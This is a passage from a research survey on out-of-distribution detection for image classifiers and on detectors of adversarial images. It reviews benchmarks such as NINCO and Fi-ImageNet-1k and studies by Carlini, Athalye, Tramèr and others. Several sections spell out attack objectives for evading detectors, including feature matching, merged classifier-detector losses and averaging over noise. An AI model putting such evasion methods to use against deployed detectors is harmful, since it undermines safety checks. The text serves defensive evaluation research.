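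Normalisation also fixed the score's failures on artificial images that should be easy to detect, such as noise and single-colour pictures. In the three networks that Müller and Hein highlight, the plain score failed on between 5 and 14 of 17 such image types, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

The results behind these averages vary widely between networks and datasets. The FPR@95 of Mahalanobis++ ranged from 17.7% on the best network to 52.5% on the worst, so the choice of network mattered more than normalisation did. On SwinV2-B, a mid-sized transformer, it was 1.6% for plant photographs from iNaturalist and 31.3% for NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD dataset of 5,879 images. On SSB-hard, the other near-OOD dataset, the same network's rate was 62.0% with Mahalanobis++ and 47.8% with the energy score, which did better.

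### Anomalies with familiar labels

Many OOD datasets contain images of the classes they are supposed to exclude. This label contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, because accepting such an image is correct but counts as an error. Suppose 30% of a dataset's images show known classes, and a detector accepts 10% of the true anomalies. At the usual threshold it should also accept about 95% of the known-class images, so its measured FPR@95 would be about 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10% = 35.5%.

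The NINCO team drew 400 images from each of eleven popular OOD datasets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object, which left between 151 and 383 images per dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) compared detection on these cleaned samples with detection on the full datasets, using EVA02-L, a strong classifier. FPR@95 was lower on the cleaned samples for all eleven datasets, averaging 12.2% compared with 22.6% on the full datasets. For the Species dataset, it was 15.1% compared with 40.2%.

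Both averages use the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, so they overstate the detectors' performance. The improvement from cleaning is still large. Much of the apparent difficulty of the older ImageNet benchmarks came from wrong labels, although SSB-hard remained among the hardest datasets after cleaning, at 24.0%.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues then looked for the opposite mistake, images labelled with an ImageNet class that show something else. They started from ReImageNet, another 2026 project, in which annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The annotators left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as outside ImageNet's classes and 2,123 as uncertain.

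Two experienced annotators judged each of the 2,597 images independently, using five kinds of evidence:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- results from a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen in place of the original label

An image counted as OOD only if two annotators could name what it showed and saw no object from any ImageNet class in it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

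The annotators confirmed 655 images as OOD, covering 522 kinds of thing. They found an ImageNet class in another 962 and could not decide on the remaining 980. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as outside ImageNet, they confirmed only 205 and found ImageNet classes in 197. Slightly more than half of the 655 show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. In others the label is further off, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

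Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. The best combination was relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3, a pretrained network with 6.7 billion parameters. Its FPR@95 was 64.4%, meaning it accepted almost two thirds of the anomalies. With a standard ResNet, the best detector accepted 80.2%. None of the 22 other classifiers they tested improved on 64.4%.

With EVA02-L and the best detector for each dataset, FPR@95 was 3.8 times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k (65.0%) as on NINCO (16.9%). The small number of images can't explain this gap, since the margin of error with 655 images is less than four percentage points.

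They also tested vision-language models, which can classify an image without ImageNet training by comparing its features with those of the class names. Detectors that used only the ImageNet class names accepted at least 71.8% of the anomalies. Adding names of things outside ImageNet helped, because the detector could then flag images that matched those names better than the ImageNet names. The best list combined dictionary words with about 20 lookalikes that GPT-5.4 had suggested for each ImageNet class. With this list, one model reached an FPR@95 of 51.2%, the lowest of any realistic combination.

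When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the same model the correct names of all 522 kinds of anomaly, its FPR@95 fell to 6.0%. No real detector would have that list, but the result shows that the model's features contained most of the information needed to detect these anomalies.

A detector in ordinary use would probably do better than 64.4%, because these images had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. The training data may also be a problem, since ImageNet's training images went through a similar labelling process and probably contain similar mistakes. If a network has learned from pictures of clouds labelled as wool, a feature-space detector may well treat another such picture as normal.

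### Unusual features and unknown classes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better scores will not fix such failures, because having unusual features is different from belonging to an unknown class. A detector may flag an odd photograph of a familiar object and fail to flag the fox from the first section.

Even a perfect model of the normal data may not close this gap. The paper shows this with an example in which each input is a single number. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that knows the normal distribution exactly would flag inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging the largest numbers gives 0.92, because almost no anomalies lie below −1 while many normal inputs do. But if the anomalies were centred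 on −2, flagging the largest numbers would work very badly. The best rule depends on where the anomalies are, which a detector cannot learn from normal data alone.

The paper reports a similar result for the features of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Replacing the Gaussian model's covariance matrix with cruder and cruder versions made the model fit the normal data worse but improved detection at every step. By contrast, Müller and Hein found that normalisation made the features fit the Gaussian model better and also improved detection in most networks. A better fit seems to improve detection with some networks and worsen it with others.

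The paper also examines several common remedies:

- **Combining features and logits.** Adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence helped some networks on images of textures but gave no clear advantage on two other datasets.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights.** Researchers often do this by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unknown classes still exist.
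- **Adding a class for everything else.** The paper trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

### What training discards

If learning from labels lets a classifier discard the features that distinguish an unknown class, training without labels might help, for example by teaching the network to recognise when two altered images come from the same original.

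Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this can fail for the same reason. Suppose an image x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁, and the class labels depend only on x₂. Training looks for features z that minimise

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁)

where y₁ is the answer to the training task and I measures how much information two quantities share. The first term penalises keeping information about the image, and the second rewards keeping what the task needs. Since x₂ is useless for the task, features that do the task fully and minimise this quantity contain nothing about x₂. They therefore contain nothing about the class, and no detector that reads them can distinguish known classes from unknown ones.

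To test this, they trained networks on a random 75% of a dataset's classes and used the rest as anomalies, so that normal images and anomalies were as alike as possible. The table compares AUROCs for softmax confidence from a classifier trained with labels and Mahalanobis distance from a network trained without them.

| Dataset | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 0.708 | 0.550 |
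| Car models | 0.692 | 0.527 |
| Dishes of food | 0.788 | 0.644 |

Labels clearly helped, but detection was still poor. Even the classifier trained with labels accepted 88% of the unfamiliar facial expressions at the 95% threshold. Training without labels worked fairly well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the classes in those datasets looking more different from each other.

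The theorem assumes that training removes everything the task doesn't need, but real networks keep some of it. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, described in the previous section, the directions the classifier hardly used best revealed house numbers. So training can discard the information a detector needs, but we have to measure how much it discards in practice.

The main reply to these criticisms is that pretraining, feature normalisation and cleaner benchmarks have all raised scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that larger models and more pretraining help, but objects that progress on hard anomalies is very slow and that the best detector still performs well below a classifier trained on examples of the anomalies.

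Fi-ImageNet-1k supports both sides. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered the best FPR@95 in all seven pairs of otherwise matching networks, but only by 4.7 percentage points on average. The experiment with the correct names suggests that good features can contain the necessary information while the detector has no way to identify which part matters. The critics seem right that normal data alone can't guarantee detection of an unknown class. But the best detectors catch more than 80% of the anomalies in NINCO, so calling the whole approach "fundamentally flawed" goes too far.

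### Text and materials

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs. The "wrong questions" paper includes one test on text, using BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Detectors based on uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. The SNLI figure is weaker evidence of failure because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so accepting its examples is arguably correct.

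In a larger test from materials science, *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) applied 15 detectors to neural networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. The anomalies were materials with a chemical composition or crystal structure that the network had not seen in training, for example nitrides or cubic crystals. Across 264 combinations of task, network and type of anomaly, every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for guessing. The best detector, which compares feature vectors by the angle between them, averaged 0.531.

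To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both normal and anomalous materials. On three of the five tasks, its average AUROC was also about 0.5, so the features contained almost no usable information about the anomalies. One of these tasks was predicting how strongly a material resists compression. The network may need little more than density and average bond stiffness for this, so it could ignore the details of composition and symmetry that define the anomalies. On the other two tasks, the linear classifier averaged 0.60 and the detectors averaged 0.52, which suggests that the detectors missed some available information. The gap shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.04 when the classifier is compared with only the best detector.

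The networks in this benchmark predict a number instead of a class, so their features have no class clusters for a Mahalanobis score to use. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's predictions were also no worse for anomalous materials than for normal ones. In the other 153, detection tended to improve as the network's errors on the anomalies grew. Even so, the detectors were of limited use for finding bad predictions. Discarding the materials that a detector flagged as most anomalous gave at most 37% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the errors would have.

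## What happened when attackers took detectors of adversarial images into account?

Many detectors of adversarial images caught nearly all such images in their designers' tests but failed against attackers who knew about the detectors. Three studies from 2017 to 2020, all co-written by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, showed this. The anomalies here are slightly altered images from the classifier's own classes, not the OOD images of the previous section.

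### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with the three levels of knowledge described in the first section. None withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Even against a zero-knowledge attacker, six were much less effective than their designers believed. The designers had often tested with weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, whereas Carlini and Wagner used a many-step attack.

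The kernel density detector flags an image if its final-layer features lie in a sparse region of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 it failed even when the attacker didn't try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found the closest adversarial image to each test image, and 80% of the time the detector gave the adversarial image a higher likelihood than the original. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

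The detector did catch zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so there the attacker had to adapt. Carlini and Wagner's standard attack, introduced in the first section, penalises an altered version x′ of an image x for failing to fool the classifier. The penalty is

ℓ(x′) = max( highest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ )

This penalty is positive while another class leads, and it stops falling once the target class leads by κ. To evade the detector, the attacker adds a second penalty ℓ₂:

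minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), with ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − ε, 0 )

KDE(x′) is the density estimate, and ε is the median of −log KDE over the training images. If ε is 4, an image with a −log KDE of 7 has a penalty of 3, and an image at 4 or below has none. The attacker therefore only needs an image that looks at least as normal as half of the training images.

To run this attack, Carlini and Wagner first found an adversarial image while ignoring the detector, then started from that image and reduced both penalties together. The attack worked on digits, but the detector raised the mean distortion (the straight-line distance from the original) from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. Hiding the detector's details didn't help further, because an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded with the same distortion.

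Another of the ten detectors is a neural network that takes an early hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier as input. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial". They set this class's logit to (D + 1) times the largest ordinary logit, where D is the detector's output and is positive when the detector flags the image. The extra class therefore has the largest logit exactly when the detector flags the image. Any attack that makes the merged function output an ordinary wrong class fools both the classifier and the detector.

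The detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. When a zero-knowledge attacker used the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of normal images. The merged attack defeated it completely, with mean distortion rising from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

The table compares the mean distortion the attack needed with and without each of five detectors. Distances are not comparable between the two datasets.

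| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network that reads a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

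MNIST digits were a misleading test for one of the ten detectors. It checks how strongly an image uses the directions in which pixel values hardly vary, and adversarial digits used these directions much more than normal digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels. These are almost always zero because the makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger black canvas, and a typical attack brightens some of them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border unchanged.

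### Why a failed attack proves little

The dropout detector runs the classifier about thirty times on the same image, each time with a different random set of units switched off. It flags the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner first tried the merged-function attack, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. They looked for the cause and found that no single constant c could balance the parts of the objective, because the detector measures variation in the softmax probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack.

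Carlini and Wagner then dropped the detector's score from the objective. The new attack samples several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and adds up the ordinary penalty ℓ over all of them. If every copy confidently chooses the same wrong class, the outputs hardly vary, so the detector does not flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed five times the usual distortion, though the change remained imperceptible. They considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

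Some other results that suggest robustness deserve the same suspicion. *When Not to Classify* (2017) reports that an attack with full knowledge of the classifier and detector got past both in at most about 25% of attempts. The detector's threshold allowed a high false-positive rate of 14%. The paper concludes that such attacks are "not so easy" to craft, but its evidence is one attack with one objective, and the dropout case shows how much a different objective can change the result.

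### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences from nine papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Most of these defences were designed to classify altered images correctly instead of detecting them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, where following the gradient does not lead the attacker to a successful attack even though one exists. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

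One of the six was the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) score, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image's features. Ma and colleagues, who designed it, had tried an adaptive attack that penalised high LID and put no limit on distortion, and its success rate was 0%. Without a limit, an attacker can turn the image into a photograph of something else, so the optimisation must have been failing.

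The cause was the neighbour search. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current nearest neighbours, but as the features move, other training images become the nearest neighbours, and the gradient's direction is wrong for them.

Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial images, in effect raising κ, and ignored the detector instead of repairing this attack. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 4/255) cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. High LID was apparently a by-product of the attacks that Ma and colleagues had studied. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they had intended LID as a way to study adversarial images, not as a defence.

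### Mahalanobis under attack

To test their Mahalanobis detector against an adaptive attack, Lee and colleagues generated "garbage" images by minimising the distance from the image's features to a class mean, then checked whether detectors caught them. This shows whether nonsense images can pass as normal, but not whether a slightly altered photograph can. They also report that input pre-processing was very useful for catching the garbage images, but the objective they give for the attacker omits the pre-processing step, which an attacker with full knowledge would include.

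Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested the detectors more directly in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*. They altered each image to bring its features closer to those of a nearby normal image from a different class. This fooled the Mahalanobis detector 80% of the time and LID 72% of the time. The Mahalanobis detector also generalised badly to attacks it had not been tuned on. In the worst case, when both the attack and the attacked network changed, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

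Mao and colleagues propose a detector, a small transformer that takes an image's nearest neighbours as input, and the same attack fooled it only 16% of the time. They attribute this to the neighbour search, which has no usable gradient, and say that the older scores are vulnerable because an attacker can differentiate them. The LID result is a good reason to doubt this explanation, because LID also depends on a neighbour search that defeats gradient attacks, and an attack that never differentiated its score still fooled it. The 16% rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong detector.

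An attack aimed at one detector is also a poor test of another. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, attacked their own detector, which measures how close an image lies to the training images that most support the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy dropped only from 91.95% to 90.81%. The Mahalanobis detector's accuracy on the same images rose from 90.70% to 92.29%, but this isn't evidence that it resists adaptive attacks, because the attack wasn't aimed at it.

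Cohen and colleagues conclude that their detector is robust, but the two parts of their attack's objective seem to conflict. One part pushes the altered image towards a different label, while the other pulls its features towards training images that support the original label. They acknowledge that the attack should have used the altered image's own neighbours, but say that differentiating the neighbour search was not feasible.

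*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives the clearest recent result on the Mahalanobis detector, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that flags 5% of normal images. The detector caught every adversarial image when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker added the Mahalanobis distance to the loss, over a wide range of weights on that term. The attack remained just as successful and needed no larger changes to the images.

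The attacker didn't need the detector's parameters either, since a second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data, also caught none of the images. The experiment used much larger alterations than the attacks described above, so it doesn't show that an almost invisible change would be enough. Detectors based on energy and softmax confidence caught none of the images even before the attacker adapted.

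### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020 most designers of defences tested them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all came with such a test, and several used features or logits to detect attacks. The researchers' own attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what its designers had claimed. The researchers contacted the designers of all thirteen, and those of twelve replied and confirmed the findings.

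One of them, *The Odds are Odd*, assumes that adversarial images are less stable under random noise than normal ones. Let z be the logits, y the predicted class and i any other class. The detector flags the image if this quantity is too high for some i:

average over noise of [ z_i(x + noise) − z_y(x + noise) ] + [ z_y(x) − z_i(x) ]

The first part is high when noise often changes the prediction, and the second is high when the classifier is very confident. The first part therefore detects standard attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because they produce images right next to the boundary between classes, where noise easily flips the prediction. The second detects standard attacks that change the image as much as their budget allows, because these make the classifier unusually confident.

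Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by copying a normal image. They picked a photograph x_t from another class and altered x to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The altered image then produces logits similar to those of an ordinary photograph, with a normal level of confidence. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for that setting. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged their objective over random noise, detection fell to zero, below the rate of false alarms on normal images.

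The same idea works on hidden features. Another of the thirteen defences combines three networks, random sampling and a separate check for unusual output probabilities. Its CIFAR-10 version takes as input the features Φ(x) of an existing image classifier, so Tramèr and colleagues ignored the later stages and matched the features of the adversarial image x′ to those of a target image x_t by minimising ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖². The attack succeeded every time.

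Feature matching is a problem for feature-space detectors in general, because none of the scores in the second section can catch an anomaly whose features match normal ones. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how closely the attacker can match those features within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this is much harder when the classifier has been trained on adversarial images.

A third detector, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, makes two checks that seem hard to pass together. It flags an image if random noise changes the output too much, which happens close to a class boundary, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the prediction, which happens far from one. Its designers tested it with an attack that combined four losses into a sum. Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could optimise all four at once and used a much simpler attack. They made a high-confidence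 adversarial image, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

Tramèr and colleagues were only partly successful against asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial images. One version runs an ordinary classifier and then uses the detector for the predicted class to decide whether to accept the image. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, which wasted effort because only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and attacked only its detector, which cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. In a second version, which classifies using the detectors alone, accuracy fell from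 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point, so they doubted that a better attack would reduce these figures much further.

Attackers still had trouble combining a classifier's loss with a detector's, because progress on one can undo progress on the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) offers a general remedy that takes only a few extra lines of code. At each step, the attacker optimizes one of the two losses rather than their sum, and moves perpendicular to the other loss's gradient so that a small step leaves that loss roughly unchanged.

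### Rules for a fair test

The three studies propose overlapping rules for testing a defence. Some concern what the designer claims:

- State what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change, then make a claim that others can test, such as 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value by an attacker with full access.
- Assume at least that the attacker knows the network's architecture and how it was trained, and can submit images to it. Don't cap the attacker's computing time at a few thousand steps.
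- Report both detections and false alarms, and release the code.

The rules about the attack are harder to follow. The attacker should design it after the defence is final, and redesign it if the defence changes. The attack should target the whole system, including any pre-processing. The attacker should start with plain gradient descent and add to it only where it fails. Tramèr and colleagues also ask for a "consistent" loss, one whose improvement always brings the attacker closer to success. The designers' own attack on asymmetrical adversarial training broke this rule, because it could have improved the loss by raising every detector's score by the same amount, which would not have changed the prediction.

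Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A one-step attack works better than a many-step one.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- Success stays below 100% however large the permitted change.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images that gradient descent misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

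These checks can expose a bad attack, but passing them all doesn't prove that the attack is good. Tramèr and colleagues warn against turning their own attacks into a standard test, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also doubt that software can replace a person who studies the particular defence. AutoAttack, the best automated attack at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and it only partly succeeded on two of those four that they broke completely.

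### What detection papers do in 2026

Designers now know they should run adaptive tests, but they don't always run strong ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a "persistent cycle" of defences and the adaptive attacks that break them. It also says that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

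Some papers focus instead on whether a detector generalises to new data and new attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for signs of attack in the features of models that take both images and text. It lists three test settings: the same dataset, a different dataset, and an attack method other than the one used to choose the features. None involves an attacker trying to evade the detector. As happened with LID, a detector can do well on several known attacks and still miss one that its designers didn't try.

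Other papers argue that an adaptive attack would be too difficult. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies medical scans, says that the Mahalanobis detector remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It proposes a detector that adds random noise to the scan and measures how the prediction changes, and argues that evading this detector is as hard as making an attack that survives noise. This isn't very reassuring, because Tramèr and colleagues made such attacks in 2020 by averaging over the noise.

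*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) does test its detector against an existing adaptive attack, called OARS. The detector watches the sequence of images a user submits for the many similar queries that an attacker without access to the network has to make. OARS succeeded only by adding a lot of visible noise, and the paper argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same. The test is useful, but other researchers designed OARS to beat earlier detectors. Tramèr and colleagues call reusing such an attack a sanity check, and the result doesn't establish what a new attack would need.

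*GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a hidden-feature detector from one network to another, comes closer to following the rules. Its final evaluation uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) also wrote adaptive attacks for their own detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. The detector rounds each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number, and a secret string of bits determines the direction for each pixel. It then compares the image's neighbours in the network's feature space with its neighbours among the rounded images. A small alteration tends to move the features a lot and the rounded image much less, and the detector flags the mismatch. Accuracy was above 95% on 12 of 13 ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Against attackers who tried to keep the two sets of neighbours consistent, detection was between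 84% and 90% on three datasets.

Kaul and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but the attacker didn't know the secret bits. Withholding them is legitimate if a real defender could keep them secret, but it makes the test closer to Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge level than to perfect knowledge. It is also hard to compute gradients through rounding and neighbour searches, so a stronger attack may have been possible. The guarantee in the paper's title rests on assumptions about how alterations affect the network's features, and an attacker can look for alterations that violate them.

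## What happened when OOD detectors themselves were attacked?

When researchers made small changes to images to manipulate an OOD detector's score, even the strongest detectors failed, including some that had been nearly perfect on unattacked images. In these attacks, the attacker alters an image of something unfamiliar so that the detector accepts it, or a normal image so that the detector rejects it. The previous section's attacks instead altered images from known classes to fool a classifier without being caught.

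### Garbage images

Lee and colleagues' 2018 test, mentioned in the previous section, was an early attack of this kind. They generated "garbage" images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance, in one experiment at only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and in another at the end of every block. The images looked like random noise, yet the classifier assigned them to the attack's target class. The Mahalanobis detector distinguished them from real test images better than softmax confidence, ODIN and local intrinsic dimensionality did, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the method is "robust to the attacks".

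This result is strange, because an image optimised for a small distance should have one. If the detector still flags it, either the optimisation stopped too early or the attacker left out part of what the detector computes, such as the pre-processing step. In either case, a better attack might succeed.

The test also left out the most relevant attacks on an OOD detector, which are altering a real photograph of an unfamiliar object so that the detector accepts it and altering a normal photograph so that the detector rejects it. The attack did not account for the weights that combine the layers into the final score.

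### One brightness step

Chen and colleagues ran these missing tests in 2020. Their attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, one step on the brightness scale, and had ten gradient steps. Against detectors based on softmax confidence, it raised the classifier's confidence on an anomaly or spread its probabilities for a normal image more evenly across the classes.

Against the Mahalanobis detector, they attacked the full weighted score:

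p(x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁M₁(x′) + α₂M₂(x′) + … + b)))

Here p is the detector's probability that the image is normal, M₁, M₂ and so on are the scores at each layer, and α and b are the weights and offset that the defender has fitted. The attacker raises p for an anomaly and lowers it for a normal image. Although this attack also ignored pre-processing, ODIN, Mahalanobis and outlier exposure all failed badly against it. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the false positive rate of outlier exposure rose by 95.5 percentage points.

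Chen and colleagues used DenseNets, a standard type of image network, rather than large pretrained models. Pretraining had greatly improved near-OOD detection, so it might have helped here too.

### A pretrained transformer

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested an attack on an OOD detector that used a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The anomalies were 128 images from CIFAR-10. The attack moved every pixel value by 0.0003 in the direction that lowered the detector's score, and repeated this step 30 times. Fort recorded each image's score when the largest change to any pixel value reached 1/255.

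| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

CLIP is a vision-language model, and its detector had the names of both the normal and the anomalous classes.

An AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, arises when the attack makes the anomalies look more normal than the normal images. In the first section's example, the normal inputs scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 and the anomalies 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, for an AUROC of 0.92. Suppose an attacker lowers every anomaly's score by 5.5. The anomalies now score −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so an anomaly scores higher than a normal input in only 9 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.36. In a real case from Fort, most normal images had Mahalanobis scores around 1,000 and most anomalies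 around 2,800, but the attack lowered the score of one picture of an aeroplane from 2,800 to about 600.

The defender can't exploit this by flagging low scores instead of high ones. The new rule would miss unaltered anomalies, which still score high, and an attacker who knew the rule could stop lowering the score once it was typical of normal inputs.

The relative Mahalanobis score held up best, but its AUROC of 0.718 means that at least 24% of the attacked anomalies, and possibly all of them, pass at the usual threshold. At that threshold, the detector flags an image only if it scores higher than 95% of normal images. If a share p of the attacked anomalies were flagged, they alone would contribute at least 0.95p to the AUROC, so p can be at most 0.718/0.95, or 76%.

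Fort also tried averaging the scores of two networks. With plain Mahalanobis, the pair had an AUROC of 0.69 under attack, compared with 0.56 and 0.55 for the networks alone. Using relative Mahalanobis for both networks raised the pair's AUROC to 0.79. Far-OOD detection was no more robust. With house numbers as the anomalies, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.994 to 0.345 for plain Mahalanobis and from 0.972 to 0.432 for relative Mahalanobis, so the relative score kept little of its advantage over the plain one.

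The biggest caveat is image size. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, and Fort enlarged the CIFAR pictures before attacking them, which gave the attacker 442,368 numbers to change instead of 3,072. When the attack could change only the original small picture, before enlargement, the AUROC fell only to 0.931 for Mahalanobis and 0.901 for relative Mahalanobis. An attacker limited to tiny pictures would therefore have done much less damage at this budget. But most real photographs are large, and the detectors that Chen and colleagues broke took small images directly, so low resolution isn't a reliable defence.

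### Attacks in both directions

A budget of 1/255 is small for this field. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) used 8/255, which they argue still leaves the content of a CIFAR image unchanged. They attacked the normal images, the anomalies, or both, using ten gradient steps aimed at the detector's score. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over eight sets of anomalies.

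| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, Mahalanobis | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |

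OpenGAN is a network that learns to distinguish normal inputs from both real and generated anomalies. The classifier in the last row learned from both attacked and ordinary images.

The transformer with the Mahalanobis score was the best detector without an attack but among the worst under attack. Its AUROC was 0.000 when both anomalies and normal images were attacked, which means that practically every anomaly looked more normal than every normal image. This is the harshest test, because attacking both kinds of image in effect doubles the attacker's budget. The third column of numbers covers an attacker who only wants to get anomalies past the detector, and there the same detector performed at chance.

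The Mahalanobis detector was much easier to fool by perturbing normal images than by perturbing anomalies, and the reverse was true of softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis formula suggests this is because a small push in any direction where normal features hardly vary adds a lot to the distance, and there are many such directions. To lower the distance, the attacker has to bring the features close to a class mean in all directions at once. Softmax confidence is easy to raise, as the confident predictions on noise in the first section showed.

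The relative score's advantage in Fort's near-OOD test did not carry over here. When the anomalies were attacked, it scored slightly lower than plain Mahalanobis with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and somewhat higher with CIFAR-100 (0.361 compared with 0.279). Of the methods Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested, only their own trained defence, ATD, stayed above 0.5 when both the normal data and the anomalies were attacked.

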